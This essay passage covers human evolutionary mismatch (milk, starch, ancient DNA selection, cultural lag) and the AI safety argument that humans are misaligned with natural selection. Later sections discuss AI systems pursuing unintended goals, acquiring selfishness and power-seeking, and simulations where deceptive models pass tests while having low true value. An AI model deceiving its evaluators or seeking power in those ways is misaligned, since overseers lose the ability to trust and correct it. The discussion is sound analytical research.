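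$$\ln\frac{p_t}{1-p_t} = \ln\frac{p_0}{1-p_0} + t\ln(1+s).$$

Under strong selection (*s* = 0.04), a variant takes about 103 generations to rise from 5 percent to 75 percent frequency, or some 2,600 years at 25 years per generation. Its log-odds must rise by 4.04, from −2.94 to 1.10, and they rise by 0.0392 per generation. Genes have therefore had time to adapt to farming, but industrial life began only about nine generations ago, too recently for a change this large.

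| Advantage per copy (*s*) | Time to go from 5% to 75% | Frequency after nine generations, starting at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 2,600 years | 7.0% |
| 0.01 | 10,000 years | 5.4% |
| 0.001 | 100,000 years | 5.04% |

A variant would need an *s* of about 0.57 to reach a frequency of 75 percent in nine generations. Its carriers would have to raise about 57 percent more children than other people in every generation.

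The table also applies only to useful variants that are already fairly common. A new mutation in a population of 10,000 people starts as one copy in 20,000. With *s* = 0.04, it would take about 280 generations, or 7,000 years, to reach 75 percent. But it would probably disappear first, because a new mutation with this advantage has only about an 8 percent chance of surviving its first generations, when it can be lost if a few carriers have no children.

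Selection is even weaker against diseases of later life. Lloyd and colleagues point out that adapting to them takes many more generations than adapting to harms in the main reproductive years. Suppose a variant prevents a heart attack that would otherwise kill one person in ten at age 50, and that people have 1 percent of their children after that age. The variant's advantage is then 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001, which puts it in the last row of the table. Older people also help raise their grandchildren, so the true advantage would be larger, but probably not by enough to matter within a few centuries.

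### Milk

Adults' ability to digest milk is the best-known genetic response to a cultural change. Lactase, the enzyme that breaks down the milk sugar lactose, normally declines after weaning. Bacteria in the colon then ferment the undigested lactose, often causing pain and diarrhea. *Ancient DNA Analysis Reveals High Frequency of European Lactase Persistence Allele (T-13910)* describes the main European variant, which stops the decline. One copy is enough to do this, and 71 to 80 percent of people in Germany and Austria have at least one.

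Dairying began before lactase persistence became common. Itan, Powell and colleagues (2009), in *The Origins of Lactase Persistence in Europe*, note that the variant was very rare or absent among the first farmers of central Europe. *Evolution of Lactase Persistence* cites evidence that people in Turkey and Britain consumed milk or milk products when few or none of them had the trait. In 2022, a much larger study by Richard Evershed and colleagues, based on milk fats in thousands of pieces of ancient pottery, found that Europeans had used milk widely for thousands of years before the variant became common around 1000 BC.

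These people could use milk because they had cultural practices that reduced its lactose. Fermenting milk into yogurt lowers its lactose, and making cheese removes much of it in the whey. According to *Dairying and the evolution and consequences of lactase persistence in humans*, adults without the variant can also drink modest amounts of fresh milk without ill effects. *Precision nutrition across climates* reports that Central Asian herders eat a great deal of dairy food although they mostly lack the variant.

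Strong selection for the variant is hard to explain if people could manage without it. Evershed and colleagues found that the amount of milk people used did not explain when and where the variant spread. Signs of famine and of dense settlement, where infections spread easily, were much better predictors. They suggested that diarrhea from lactose is unpleasant for a healthy adult but can kill someone who is starving or ill. In a famine, people may also finish their stores of cheese and turn to fresh milk.

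The evidence for this explanation is indirect, since the researchers used population declines as a sign of famine and settlement density as a sign of infection. *The selection landscape and genetic legacy of ancient Eurasians* reports that selection near the lactase gene began thousands of years before the persistence variant appeared, so something other than milk drinking may have started it.

Evershed and colleagues argue that cultural practices compensated for the mismatch in ordinary years, and that selection acted mainly in bad ones. Such practices can hide a mismatch that reappears when they fail, so a study of only healthy dairy farmers in a good year would have found none.

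### Starch

Farming also brought more starch into people's diets, which the enzyme amylase breaks down into sugar. People have between 2 and 20 copies of *AMY1*, the gene for the amylase in saliva, and more copies produce more of the enzyme. *Recurrent evolution and selection shape structural diversity at the amylase locus* (Bolognini, Halgren and colleagues, 2024) reports higher copy numbers in traditionally farming populations than in those that traditionally fished, hunted or herded.

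They also found that, in ancient genomes from West Eurasia, the share of chromosomes with extra amylase genes rose from about 12 percent to 86 percent over the last 12,000 years, and they estimated the selection coefficient (*s*) at roughly 0.02. The sample included only 288 ancient people, but none of their simulations without selection produced as large an increase.

The extra copies are much older than farming. Bolognini and colleagues trace them to a duplication more than 279,000 years ago. Yilmaz, Karageorgiou and colleagues (2024), in *Reconstruction of the human amylase locus reveals ancient duplications seeding modern-day variation*, date the duplication to about 800,000 years ago, possibly before the ancestors of Neanderthals and modern humans separated. They report extra copies in some Neanderthals, but Bolognini and colleagues found none in the three they tested.

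The two teams also disagree about when selection acted. One of Bolognini and colleagues' models puts the strongest selection between 12,000 and 9,000 years ago, before farming reached most of Europe. Yilmaz and colleagues found an increase among European farmers within the last 4,000 years, but they counted only chromosomes with more than three copies of *AMY1*. *High-coverage ancient genomes reveal divergent population histories and prehistoric starch-related genetic variation* describes two ancient people from Japan with about nine and ten copies, which the researchers interpret as evidence that high copy numbers existed there before rice farming spread. Two people are a very small sample, but foragers also eat starchy roots and nuts, so farming may not be the only cause.

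For mismatch explanations, the age of the *AMY1* duplications matters more than the exact timing. Farmers didn't have to wait for a new mutation, because some of their ancestors already carried extra copies of the gene. A population with a lot of old genetic variation can respond to a new diet much sooner than one that depends on new mutations. The response also has a drawback, since researchers have linked extra copies of *AMY1* to tooth decay.

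### Selection in ancient DNA

Until recently, researchers had to infer most past selection from living people's DNA. They can now compare the DNA of people who lived at different times. The largest such study, *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia* (Akbari, Perry and colleagues, *Nature*, April 2026), covers 15,836 ancient people from Europe and the Near East. For each genetic variant, the researchers tested whether the date at which people lived helped to predict who carried it. They adjusted for how closely everyone was related because migration can also make a variant more or less common.

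One study found 479 places in the genome where selection had very probably pushed a variant in one direction, compared with 21 in the most productive earlier study. The results support Laland and Brown's claim that people have continued to evolve genetically in response to changes they made. Selection on genes related to immunity and metabolism was stronger in the Bronze Age than before farming.

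But most of the selection was slow. Akbari and colleagues' median estimate of *s* was 0.86 percent. They count time in units of two generations, so this corresponds to about 0.43 percent in the formula above. At that rate, a variant needs about 940 generations, or 24,000 years, to go from 5 to 75 percent, twice as long as farming has existed.

The contrast is sharper for traits that depend on many genes. Laland and Brown cite a review of selection in wild animals and plants. Its median estimate of selection would change a trait by one standard deviation in 25 generations, or about 500 years in humans. Akbari and colleagues found that a genetic score for body fat fell by about one standard deviation in 10,000 years, which is about 20 times slower. The comparison is rough because the score includes only known variants. Selection in the wild may also often reverse direction, so a strong effect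 in one generation may not add up over many.

Selection on human genes also reversed direction. A variant of the gene *TYK2* that makes people vulnerable to tuberculosis rose in frequency from almost zero to about 9 percent between 9,000 and 3,000 years ago, then fell to about 3 percent. Diseases probably came and went faster than gene frequencies could stabilize.

Adapting to one new condition can also make people less suited to another. Among people who ate wheat, the frequency of the main genetic risk factor for celiac disease, an immune reaction to gluten in wheat, rose from nearly zero to about 20 percent in the last 4,000 years. People with two copies are 19 times as susceptible. Most likely, the variant spread because it protected people against some infection and this benefit outweighed the harm from eating wheat.

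Evolutionary psychologists often argue that minds change especially slowly, because complex mental mechanisms depend on many genes that must work together. Laland and Brown reply that nobody knows the genes behind most proposed mechanisms, and that some traits that depend on many genes respond quickly to selection. Akbari and colleagues' results partly support this reply. The average genetic score that predicts schizophrenia today fell by 0.74 standard deviations over the 10,000 years studied. But this is a change of degree, and doesn't show that selection built or dismantled a mechanism.

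It is also unclear what selection was favoring. Akbari and colleagues found a rise in the score that predicts years of schooling, although there were no schools for most of the period. All these scores come from studies of people in industrial societies, where the same variants may have different effects than they had in earlier populations.

The scans also differ in some of their results. In *Global patterns of natural selection inferred using ancient DNA*, a preprint posted in January, Colbran, Terhorst and Mathieson (2026) tested 7,244 people from five regions and found only 31 signals of selection. They attribute such differences in the number of signals mainly to the significance threshold each team uses. The disagreement about diabetes is harder to explain. Akbari and colleagues report selection against variants that raise the risk of Type II diabetes, while Colbran and colleagues find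 that selection kept the overall genetic risk about the same.

Colbran and colleagues found 24 of their signals in Europe and none in Africa or South Asia, where they had less power to detect selection. So the best evidence on how fast humans adapt comes mostly from Europe. They also found that selection for the European lactase variant was strong until about 100 generations ago and then faded.

### Cultural learning

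Cultural change can be much faster than genetic change. About 42 percent of American adults smoked in 1965 and about 11 percent did in 2023, so the log-odds of smoking fell by about 0.03 a year. That is about 20 times as fast as strong selection on a gene, which changes an allele's log-odds by 0.0016 a year when *s* = 0.04.

In 2011 Robert Boyd, Peter Richerson and Joseph Henrich argued that culture, rather than individual intelligence, explains how humans came to live in nearly every habitat on Earth. No newcomer to the Arctic could invent the kayak, the snow house and the fitted fur parka in time to survive. People there learn these techniques, which have been passed down through generations, each of which may have made small improvements. Boyd and his colleagues call the result cumulative culture. Like a trait under natural selection, a useful practice can spread without anyone understanding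 why it works, as long as people tend to copy those who do well.

Henrich's best example of cultural adaptation is bitter cassava, a South American root crop containing compounds that release cyanide. In his 2015 book *The Secret of Our Success*, he describes how Tukanoan women in the Colombian Amazon scrape, grate and wash the roots, leave the solids to stand for two days, and then bake them. Boiling alone would remove the bitter taste and prevent immediate illness, but leave enough poison to do damage over many years. A woman who skipped the tedious steps would notice no harm and would probably conclude that they were unnecessary, so she does better to copy her mother's method.

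This example weakens the argument that culture can only fix harms that people notice. But the same crop shows how long a cultural fix can take. The Portuguese brought cassava to Africa in the sixteenth century without the Amazonian methods of preparing it. Some African communities developed good methods of their own, but others still suffer from cyanide poisoning, especially when drought or war leads people to shorten the processing. The poisoning can cause konzo, which paralyzes the legs.

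### When culture creates the gap

Lloyd and colleagues argue that cultural evolution also takes time and that its results may not be adaptive. Culture can therefore create a mismatch faster than it corrects one. Some ancient cities had drains, but London built its main sewer network only in the 1860s, thousands of years after people first crowded into cities. Laland and Brown are right that populations "eventually" solved the problem, but city-dwellers died of typhoid and similar diseases for a hundred generations before that.

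Cigarettes followed the same course more quickly. In 1950, more than 60 years after they became cheap, researchers showed convincingly that smoking was linked to lung cancer, and millions of people still smoke. Copying successful people is a poor way to avoid a harm that takes 30 years to appear, because a smoker can look successful for most of that time. Laland and Brown themselves cite Richerson and Boyd's argument that checking every practice would take too much effort, so a species that learns by copying will inevitably pick up some harmful ones. Small families may have spread this way.

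Institutions can also lag. Lloyd and colleagues take an example from the political scientist Robert Putnam. When Italy gave its regions their own governments in the 1970s, the northern ones mostly worked well and the southern ones badly. Putnam traced this to differences about a thousand years old. Northern towns had grown up around guilds, in which equals cooperated, while the south had inherited a military kingdom's hierarchy, in which people competed for the favor of their superiors. Lloyd and colleagues treat the southern pattern as a cultural adaptation that became a handicap when conditions changed.

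The example helps separate cultural lag from genetic lag, since nobody supposes that northern and southern Italians needed different genes to run a regional government. As a case of mismatch, it is incomplete. Putnam did not present it as one, and the north was also much richer, which makes good government easier. Lloyd and colleagues' definition also requires a harm that the old conditions did not produce, but competing for a lord's favor may have served southern peasants as badly in the twelfth century as competing for a politician's favor did in the twentieth.

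## Whether humans are misaligned with natural selection

Contraceptives and artificial sweeteners are inventions that let people satisfy an old desire without the result that used to follow. That has made them favorite examples in AI safety, the study of how to keep AI systems from doing harm. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, respectively co-founder and president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), have used such examples for years, most recently in the 2025 book of that title. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

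1. Natural selection optimized humans for inclusive fitness.
2. Humans nevertheless came to want other things, such as sex and sweet food, and they use contraception and sweeteners to get them.
3. So training an AI system toward a goal need not make the system want that goal.

An AI system is *misaligned* if it pursues ends its makers did not intend. Natural selection has no intentions, so calling a human misaligned can only mean that the person pursues something other than what we can read selection as favoring. The disputes over mismatch are directly relevant to the first two steps, which are claims about human evolution. The third step depends on how closely AI training resembles selection.

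The economist Robin Hanson (2025), in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, paraphrases the book as saying that nobody could easily have predicted ice cream, the sweetener sucralose, sex with contraception or the peacock's tail from natural selection. Evolved tastes may well be hard to foresee, but of these examples only contraception clearly involves one that now reduces fitness, because it lowers the number of births. Ice cream harms health mostly after people have had their children. People's liking for sucralose suggests that they want the taste of sugar rather than its calories, but it probably doesn't reduce fitness where most people already eat too much. A peahen that prefers a large tail is likely to have sons that other peahens prefer, so her taste may even raise her fitness.

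### What selection optimizes

Kaj Sotala disputes the first premise in *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* (2023). He argues that selection targets particular traits, and that fitness only measures how strongly selection favors them. To show this, he imagines breeding moths for a light color.

He starts with 100 moths and a gene that has a light and a dark version. Of the 200 copies, 120 are light and 80 are dark. He breeds all the moths with two light copies, three-quarters of those with one of each, and half of those with two dark copies. If each breeding moth passes on 100 copies, the light version leaves 5,400 and the dark version 2,600, so their fitnesses are

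$$\frac{5400}{120} = 45 \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{2600}{80} = 32.5.$$

A breeder who wants light moths raises the share of light gene copies from 60 to 67.5 percent in one generation. The increase measures only how strongly he favors them. The odds of a light copy grow by a factor of about 1.38, which is the 1 + *s* by which the odds of a variant grow each generation. *Concepts of fitness and selection* (2013) supports this reading. It compares four definitions of fitness and argues that fitness measures the intensity of selection under each of them, which is why biologists can state the basic theory of evolution without mentioning fitness.

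Sotala adds that the traits selection favors keep changing. Soot in industrial England made dark peppered moths harder for birds to see, so dark moths became common, and the trend reversed when the air became cleaner. Selection can also lower a population's average fitness. In an example he takes from a textbook, some bushes evolve trunks, shade their neighbors and replace them. Once every plant is a tree, the trees shade one another and produce less fruit than the bushes did because they spend so much energy on trunks.

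A long reply beneath the essay accepts most of this but denies that it damages the argument. The breeder could have chosen the color at random, and the moths' fitness would have followed his choice. In the wild the causes run the other way, because soot and birds determine which moths survive and color changes as a result. Every switch between light and dark followed the same rule, so "survival and reproduction" is a better description of what selection favored than any color.

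The reply is right about this. Sotala's correction rules out any version of the premise in which selection has a goal or steadily raises a population's fitness. But the argument depends only on a weaker premise, which neither side denies, that traits spread among our ancestors largely according to their effect on inclusive fitness. In his answer to the reply, Sotala agrees that a behavior can persist after its effect on fitness has changed, which is the simplest mismatch claim. He objects to the stronger claim that humans now do things "completely divorced" from what selection favored.

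### Three tests of misalignment

Soares and his critics reach opposite verdicts on the second premise partly because they apply different tests.

One test is what people consciously aim at. In a 2022 essay, Soares asks readers to imagine that someone offers to kill them and rebuild their atoms into an entity devoted to spreading their genes. A person who cared above all about inclusive fitness would accept at once, but hardly anyone would. *A lot of people want kids*, a page on the website of the 2025 book, similarly argues that most people, including parents, care about proxies for fitness, such as love, family and children, rather than genes. Such a proxy, or *proxy reward*, is a signal that an organism pursues and that tracked something else while selection was shaping the organism.

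*The Evolution Argument Sucks* (2026) replies that this confuses two meanings of "gene". Selection acts on heritable traits, not on particular molecules, so an animal that filled its cells with spare copies of its DNA would gain no fitness. Someone who wants a future full of people like themselves therefore wants to pass on their genes. Most people want that, so the essay counts humans as somewhat aligned.

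The point about molecules is sound. It weakens another of Soares's thought experiments, in which parents still love children who have replaced their genomes with silicon. But it doesn't explain why people would refuse the first offer, which would spread their heritable traits too. Parents also love unrelated adopted children, who add nothing to their inclusive fitness.

Jacob Cannell's *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* (2023) cites past nobles, who talked of bloodlines, as people who consciously pursued something like fitness. But noble houses usually cared most about the male line, even though a daughter's children are as closely related to their grandfather as a son's. The nobles were mainly pursuing a name and an estate. *Evolution did a surprising good job at aligning humans...to social status* makes the more modest claim that selection reliably gave many people a concern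 for status. That is plausible, but higher status goes with more children in some societies and fewer in others, so status is another proxy for fitness.

A second test compares how many descendants people leave with how many they could leave. Katja Grace, in *Have we really forsaken natural selection*, calls the usual charge "sub-maximal procreation". The argument is that if people cared about spreading their genes, rich countries would be full of families with fifty children. Some sperm donors have hundreds of children with little effort, yet few men try to become donors. Not every man could do this, because demand for donated sperm is limited. But Amish couples raise about six children each, while the Swedes in Goodman and colleagues' cohort averaged 1.7. If both rates continued for two generations, an Amish couple would have 36 grandchildren and a Swedish couple about three.

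*The Evolution Argument Sucks* suggests that people with a stronger drive to reproduce might never have built industrial civilization, so there might be fewer humans alive today. Nobody can check this, as a commenter on the essay points out. Even if it is true, it concerns total population size, and people with larger families still leave more descendants than their neighbors. The commenter thinks humans do "way better than chance but way worse than the optimum", which fits the fertility data.

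A third test is how the species has fared. Cannell argues that success under natural selection is something like the number of copies of a species' genes, and that humans score more than 10,000 times higher than a typical great ape. This figure is reasonable, since there are about eight billion people and a few hundred thousand chimpanzees. He adds that if intelligence usually led animals to abandon reproduction, we might expect to find the ruins of clever species that died out. He concedes that this evidence is biased, since a species that had died out this way would not be around to look for ruins.

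Critics beneath his essay object that selection raises a gene's share of the population, not the total number of copies. Suppose a gene gives its carriers 4 percent more children, but also burdens everyone around them, so that everyone has 10 percent fewer children once all carry it. The gene spreads anyway, because the burden falls equally on carriers and non-carriers. When it is universal, each individual has

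$$1.04 \times 0.90 = 0.936$$

times as many children as before. A population that used to replace itself exactly would shrink by 6.4 percent per generation and lose 86 percent of its members in 30 generations. Selection can therefore favor a gene that ruins the species, and large numbers are not selection's own measure of success.

Cannell answers that selection also acts on groups and species, and that the exact measure doesn't matter as long as humans do well on any reasonable one. This is a good reply to the claim that the human species has failed. But one of his commenters measures success by total body mass and finds that only cattle do better than humans, because people breed them for food. A species can flourish whatever its members want, so its numbers are poor evidence of their aims. The answer also depends on what we count. *Evolution's selection target depends on your weighting*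 points out that evolution also produced bacteria and trees, which arguably make up more of life than humans do.

| Test | Result for humans | What could change the result |
|---|---|---|
| What people aim at | Almost nobody aims at inclusive fitness | A population that knows the theory and adopts fitness as its goal |
| Descendants compared with the possible number | Far below the maximum, especially in rich countries | Genes or cultures that favor large families becoming common |
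| Numbers of the species | A great success so far | A long decline in population |

Soares's claim that humans do not try to maximize fitness is therefore compatible with Cannell's point that the human population is very large.

### What the biological critiques do to the second premise

The second premise claims both that people want things other than fitness and that acting on those wants now leads them to leave fewer descendants than they could. Critiques of mismatch apply almost entirely to the latter claim.

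Doubts about the ancestral environment and about living foragers only slightly weaken the argument that humans are misaligned with natural selection because they use contraception. Cheap, reliable contraception is new regardless of which landscape shaped humans or whether the !Kung are typical. These doubts do more to weaken claims that depression or discomfort among strangers are also examples of misalignment, because those claims depend on details of ancestral social life that are mostly unknown.

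Phenotypic plasticity casts doubt on some examples of misalignment. A poor man who spends a windfall at once, for instance, may be responding sensibly to his circumstances. But researchers have rarely measured fitness in such cases, so these examples have not been refuted.

Sotala uses a similar argument against the example of contraception. In 2022 Yudkowsky wrote that humans departed from fitness when a rapid burst of technology, including contraception, changed their environment, and not earlier, when farming began. Sotala replies that foragers have long limited their families by infanticide or neglect. He cites reports that the Aché of Paraguay disposed of about a fifth of their children, and that among the Ayoreo of Bolivia 54 of 141 recorded births ended in infanticide. Foragers, for whom children are a burden, have smaller families than farmers, who can put children to work. Sotala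 concludes that humans evolved a flexible way of weighing children against other things, and that it still works as it always has.

Sotala makes a good case that the weighing is old and flexible. But infanticide is a poor equivalent of contraception, because the mother has already gone through the strain and danger of pregnancy. It may also have served fitness in some cases, since a nomadic mother who can carry only one small child might lose both if she tried to keep two. Small families in Sweden brought no such benefit. The same way of weighing children can therefore produce a different result in a new environment, which is a mismatch. He also cites a 2022 study in which only 22 percent of people neither had nor wanted children. This suggests that most people still want a child, but the other 78 percent include parents who stop at one.

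Humans have a long history of exposure to drugs, which weakens alcohol and nicotine as examples of misalignment. Their use now looks more like an old taste satisfied with larger or faster doses. Opioids remain an example, and injecting heroin is perhaps the purest case of pursuing a signal of benefit without the benefit. But most people never inject heroin, so this case can't support a claim about humans in general.

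Which situations count as new depends on how much past environments varied. If every place unlike an African savanna were new, people's success in deserts, forests and the Arctic would count heavily against the second premise. Far fewer situations are new under Symons's test, which considers the long-term range of conditions for each trait. People's success at raising children in all those habitats also gives Sotala some support, since human desires have evidently kept working across a wide range of conditions. But contraception is new on either view, because no change in the Pleistocene climate separated sex from pregnancy.

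Niche construction makes it harder to separate a changed environment from the behavior of the animals in it. People invented the pill and learned to refine sugar because they wanted what these things provide, whereas insects that lay their eggs on solar panels did not build the panels. This can strengthen the premise that humans are misaligned with natural selection, because evolved human wants then help create the conditions in which they no longer promote fitness. *A lot of people want kids* claims that whenever technology has offered people more of what they like, "humanity has taken the bargain." But people also want their children to survive, and that wish helped produce things that raise fitness, such as drains and vaccines, which let far more children grow up.

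Low fertility is still the strongest example of human misalignment with natural selection, because it directly reduces the number of descendants people leave. Contraception doesn't fully explain it, since births were falling long before the pill.

### If every mismatch example failed

Even if low fertility also turned out to be adaptive, perhaps because small families had more descendants after ten generations, humans would still fail the test of conscious aims. Darwin published his theory in 1859, and the biologist William Hamilton worked out inclusive fitness in 1964, so almost none of our ancestors could have aimed at it. Yudkowsky's *Thou Art Godshatter* (2007) describes how people would behave if inclusive fitness were their only motive. Grandmothers, for example, would look after their grandchildren, then end their own lives once they became a net burden on the family.

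This gap between aims and fitness doesn't require a change of environment. A water flea that grows armor in a pond full of predators does well without any notion of offspring. Tooby and Cosmides hold that animals and people generally carry out inherited adaptations instead of calculating fitness. As long as conditions stay the same, wanting food, sex and safe children leads to much the same behavior as wanting fitness would, so an observer who only counted descendants could not tell which an animal wanted.

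Yudkowsky and Soares therefore need mismatch to show that selection's failure to make people want fitness makes much difference to what people do, but not to show that the failure occurred. Without examples of mismatch, a critic could say that proxies were an efficient and reliable way of producing fitness, and that nothing in human history suggests otherwise.

Low fertility is, for now, a large counterexample to the claim that humans are aligned with natural selection. If birth rates recover because the descendants of large families come to predominate, this will be partly because people who want children more have replaced people who want them less. The new majority would want children, but there is no reason to expect them to want inclusive fitness.

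## What the human case implies for trained AI

Natural selection failed to make people want fitness, and in their third step Yudkowsky and Soares predict that AI training will fail in a similar way. Several critics think this is the weakest part of their 2025 book. *Review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls the claim that AI systems will be badly misaligned however developers train them "barely justified". The human example has spread well beyond the book. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) uses it to explain how a trained model could come to have an objective of its own, since the model's objective and the training objective only have to agree on the training data. Similarly, an image classifier can label every white animal a dog without making a mistake in training if all the white animals in its training pictures are dogs.

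### How developers train a language model

A language model is a fixed arrangement of billions of numbers, called parameters or weights. Training begins with text. The model assigns probabilities to the next word in a passage, and the training algorithm measures the error *L*. It then calculates how a small change in each parameter would affect the error, and shifts all the parameters at once in the direction that reduces it:

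$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{old}} - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta_{\text{old}}).$$

Here $\theta$ stands for all the parameters, $\nabla L$ for the slope of the error with respect to each one, and $\eta$ for the step size. Developers repeat this procedure, called *gradient descent*, over trillions of words.

Developers then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times and a person, another model or an automatic test scores each attempt. The algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. For a programming task, the score may depend on whether the model's code passes a set of tests.

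Natural selection has more in common with this than one might expect. Buckman, in *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution*, points out that under a few assumptions, the expected change in a trait follows the gradient of fitness. In the standard equation for a trait that depends on many genes, the average value $\bar z$ changes in each generation by

$$\Delta \bar z = G\,\frac{d \ln \bar w}{d \bar z},$$

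where *G* is the inherited variation in the trait and $\bar w$ is average fitness. Both processes move in small steps toward a better score, without foresight. But they differ in what they change and in how closely anyone can supervise them.

| | Selection on humans | Training a language model |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | How common each gene variant is | Every parameter of the model |
| How often | Once a generation, or about every 25 years | Up to about a million times in a few months |
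| Information per step | A few bits | Enough to adjust billions of parameters |
| Inspection and correction | Nobody supervised the process | Engineers can stop, test and retrain |
| New situations | Genes stay fixed for life, but the brain keeps learning | Weights usually stay fixed after release |

Yudkowsky and Soares accept most of these differences. *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, a page on their book's website, notes that all the information selection accumulated about building a human had to fit into 3 billion DNA bases, or about 750 megabytes at two bits per base. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a 2024 model with 405 billion parameters, takes up about 1,000 times as much space at two bytes per parameter. Yudkowsky and Soares also think gradient descent can learn much more from a thousand batches of text than selection can encode in genes in a thousand generations.

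Kraus (2025) observes in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* that no engineer could pause evolution, check its progress and introduce test cases. AI developers can do all of this, but they cannot read a model's aims from its weights, so they can correct only the faults that their tests reveal.

### Pope, Byrnes and a designer called Ev

The AI researcher Quintin Pope argues that the usual comparison matches evolution with the wrong part of AI development. Selection adjusts genes rather than the connections in a brain. Genes build a brain with certain innate rewards, and the brain then learns from experience. If a brain makes two updates a second over a 20-year generation, it makes about 1.2 billion updates for each one selection makes. Evolution therefore resembles a search for a learning algorithm, in which a developer keeps changing a model's architecture and settings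 and trains a new model from scratch each time.

Pope argues that a developer could reproduce evolution's failure by the same mechanism only by making some very strange choices. The developer would have to build a learner whose rewards leave out the intended goal, give it billions of times more training than the outer process gets, and never intervene. He also rejects the idea that selection trained humans in the ancestral environment and then released them into the modern one. People today learn in the modern environment, so he regards ancestral and modern people as separate training runs of the same algorithm.

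This is a serious objection to using the human case to predict how AI will turn out. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* adds that genes could hardly specify an abstract goal that every adult will want in every environment. Natural selection's failure to instill such a goal is therefore poor evidence about training, which adjusts the network itself. It might show that developers would fail if they chose only a model's architecture and settings, but nobody is trying to align AI that way.

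However, Pope's point about continued learning doesn't rule out mismatches in humans. A child who grows up with ice cream learns to like it through a sweet-taste reward that evolved when sugar was scarce. An AI model with fixed weights may even be less flexible than the child, because a bad habit from training will persist until developers train it away.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, makes a similar case in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means an AI system with broad, human-level abilities. Byrnes says that the analogy with evolution requires three things:

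1. An outer algorithm searches automatically for an inner one.
2. The outer algorithm does most of the design work, so people do not understand how the inner one works.
3. The inner algorithm is the intelligent system and can work without the outer one.

He doubts that AGI will have all three. Engineers usually imitate nature by working out its principles, as the Wright brothers did with soaring birds, rather than by repeating evolution. He also argues that automated search suits algorithms that are complicated but take little computing power to run, such as image classifiers, whereas learning algorithms have simple principles but take enormous computing power. He therefore compares the genome to the code that engineers write, learning within a lifetime to training, and an adult to the trained model.

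Today's language models fit the three conditions better than the systems Byrnes had in mind. Gradient descent finds weights that nobody can fully interpret, and the released model answers questions without further updates. Byrnes doubted that models of this kind would be enough for AGI on their own, so the strength of his argument depends partly on what kind of system developers build.

Byrnes doesn't think the better comparison is reassuring. In a later discussion he imagines a designer called Ev, who built human brains on the savanna 100,000 years ago and wanted people to maximize their inclusive fitness. She wrote a powerful learning algorithm and gave it sensible rewards, such as pain for injury and pleasure for sweet food when people were hungry. She tested her humans on the savanna, adjusted the settings and then left them alone.

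Ev would be surprised by what humans did next. They invented ice cream and satisfied their urge to explore by playing video games at home. Some came to care a lot about the position of Jupiter in the sky. Others disliked the drives she gave them and took drugs to change them, such as Ozempic to reduce hunger or Adderall to improve attention. Byrnes concludes that developers should expect similar surprises from an AI system that can invent technology and act without detailed supervision, even if they design its rewards carefully.

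Unlike natural selection, Ev is a designer with intentions, so the example avoids the objection that evolution has no goals. But its conclusion depends on her leaving. AI developers can keep testing a system, although this may become harder once it acts largely on its own.

### What defenders need from the analogy

Some defenders of the analogy reply to critics that they use humans only to show that optimizing for one thing can produce a system with a different goal, not to infer that AI will be misaligned because humans are. Learning within a lifetime can show the same thing, since people do not simply value whatever maximizes their future rewards.

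*The Evolution Argument Sucks* accepts this weak version. But one example can't show how often the outcome occurs, so it doesn't support the book's prediction that AI preferences are almost certain to differ from human ones. A commenter on the essay says the underlying argument does not need evolution. Many different systems can reach the same low training error, so that error alone does not tell us how any of them will behave elsewhere.

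Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), who founded the AI company Mechanize, reject the stronger claim in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They argue that gradient descent is more like learning in the brain than like evolution, because gradient descent and learning both adjust the network that produces behavior. This should make behavior easier to predict from training. For example, a person who grows up in a culture that universally condemns lending at interest will very probably condemn it too.

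Yudkowsky and Soares start from the same difference but reach the opposite conclusion. They suggest that selection sometimes made people truly friendly because a small genome could not hold a complete guide to faking friendliness. Gradient descent has room for many more patterns, so it could produce a system that looks friendly in every training situation without being truly friendly.

The two sides disagree about what happens outside the training data. More precise control lets developers fit a model to that data more closely, but the data can't determine which of two motives the model acquires if both would lead to the same behavior in every case it contains. In the lending example, medieval merchants who grew up under the Church's ban on interest also learned to hide interest in the exchange rates of their contracts. Their upbringing was a better predictor of what they would condemn than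 of what they would do when a loophole appeared.

### Whether AI systems will undergo selection themselves

Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich raise a separate possibility in *The Selfish Machine*. If AI systems compete and the successful ones multiply, they may undergo natural selection and acquire vices it often produces, such as selfishness and a hunger for power. Richard Lewontin's minimal conditions for natural selection are that individuals vary, offspring resemble their parents, and some variants leave more offspring than others. AI models may meet these conditions, since developers copy successful designs and drop others.

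Boudry and Friederich reply that meeting the minimal conditions is not enough. They see AI development so far as closer to domestication, in which people choose which variants to copy and can favor obedience. The danger would grow if AI systems began to reproduce without human supervision.

*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) models when such selection would favor alignment, which it defines as serving humans in ways that reduce an AI system's own replication. In the model, selection favors alignment only if people reward or restore aligned systems in particular. If every system gets the same benefits, aligned ones still replicate less. But because growth multiplies over generations, as in the example of wet and dry years, alignment can spread even if aligned systems replicate less in normal times, as long as people rescue them in a crisis.

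Suppose aligned systems make 2 percent fewer copies in each normal generation, but 80 percent of them survive a crisis, compared with 50 percent of the others. If a crisis comes every 20 generations, their relative growth over one cycle is

$$0.98^{19} \times \frac{0.8}{0.5} \approx 1.09,$$

so aligned systems spread. If a crisis comes every 30 generations, the figure is 0.89, and they decline.

People's choices can also favor the wrong trait. *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (2026) treats models as a population that inherits training data, design features and training objectives. In most simulated cases, the alignment strategies ended with deceptive models, which scored well on tests but had low true value. Only combining better evaluators with changing tests prevented this without greatly reducing the models' fitness. The result depends on the simulation's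 assumptions, but it shows that the results of domestication depend on how good the breeder's tests are.

### Evidence from trained models

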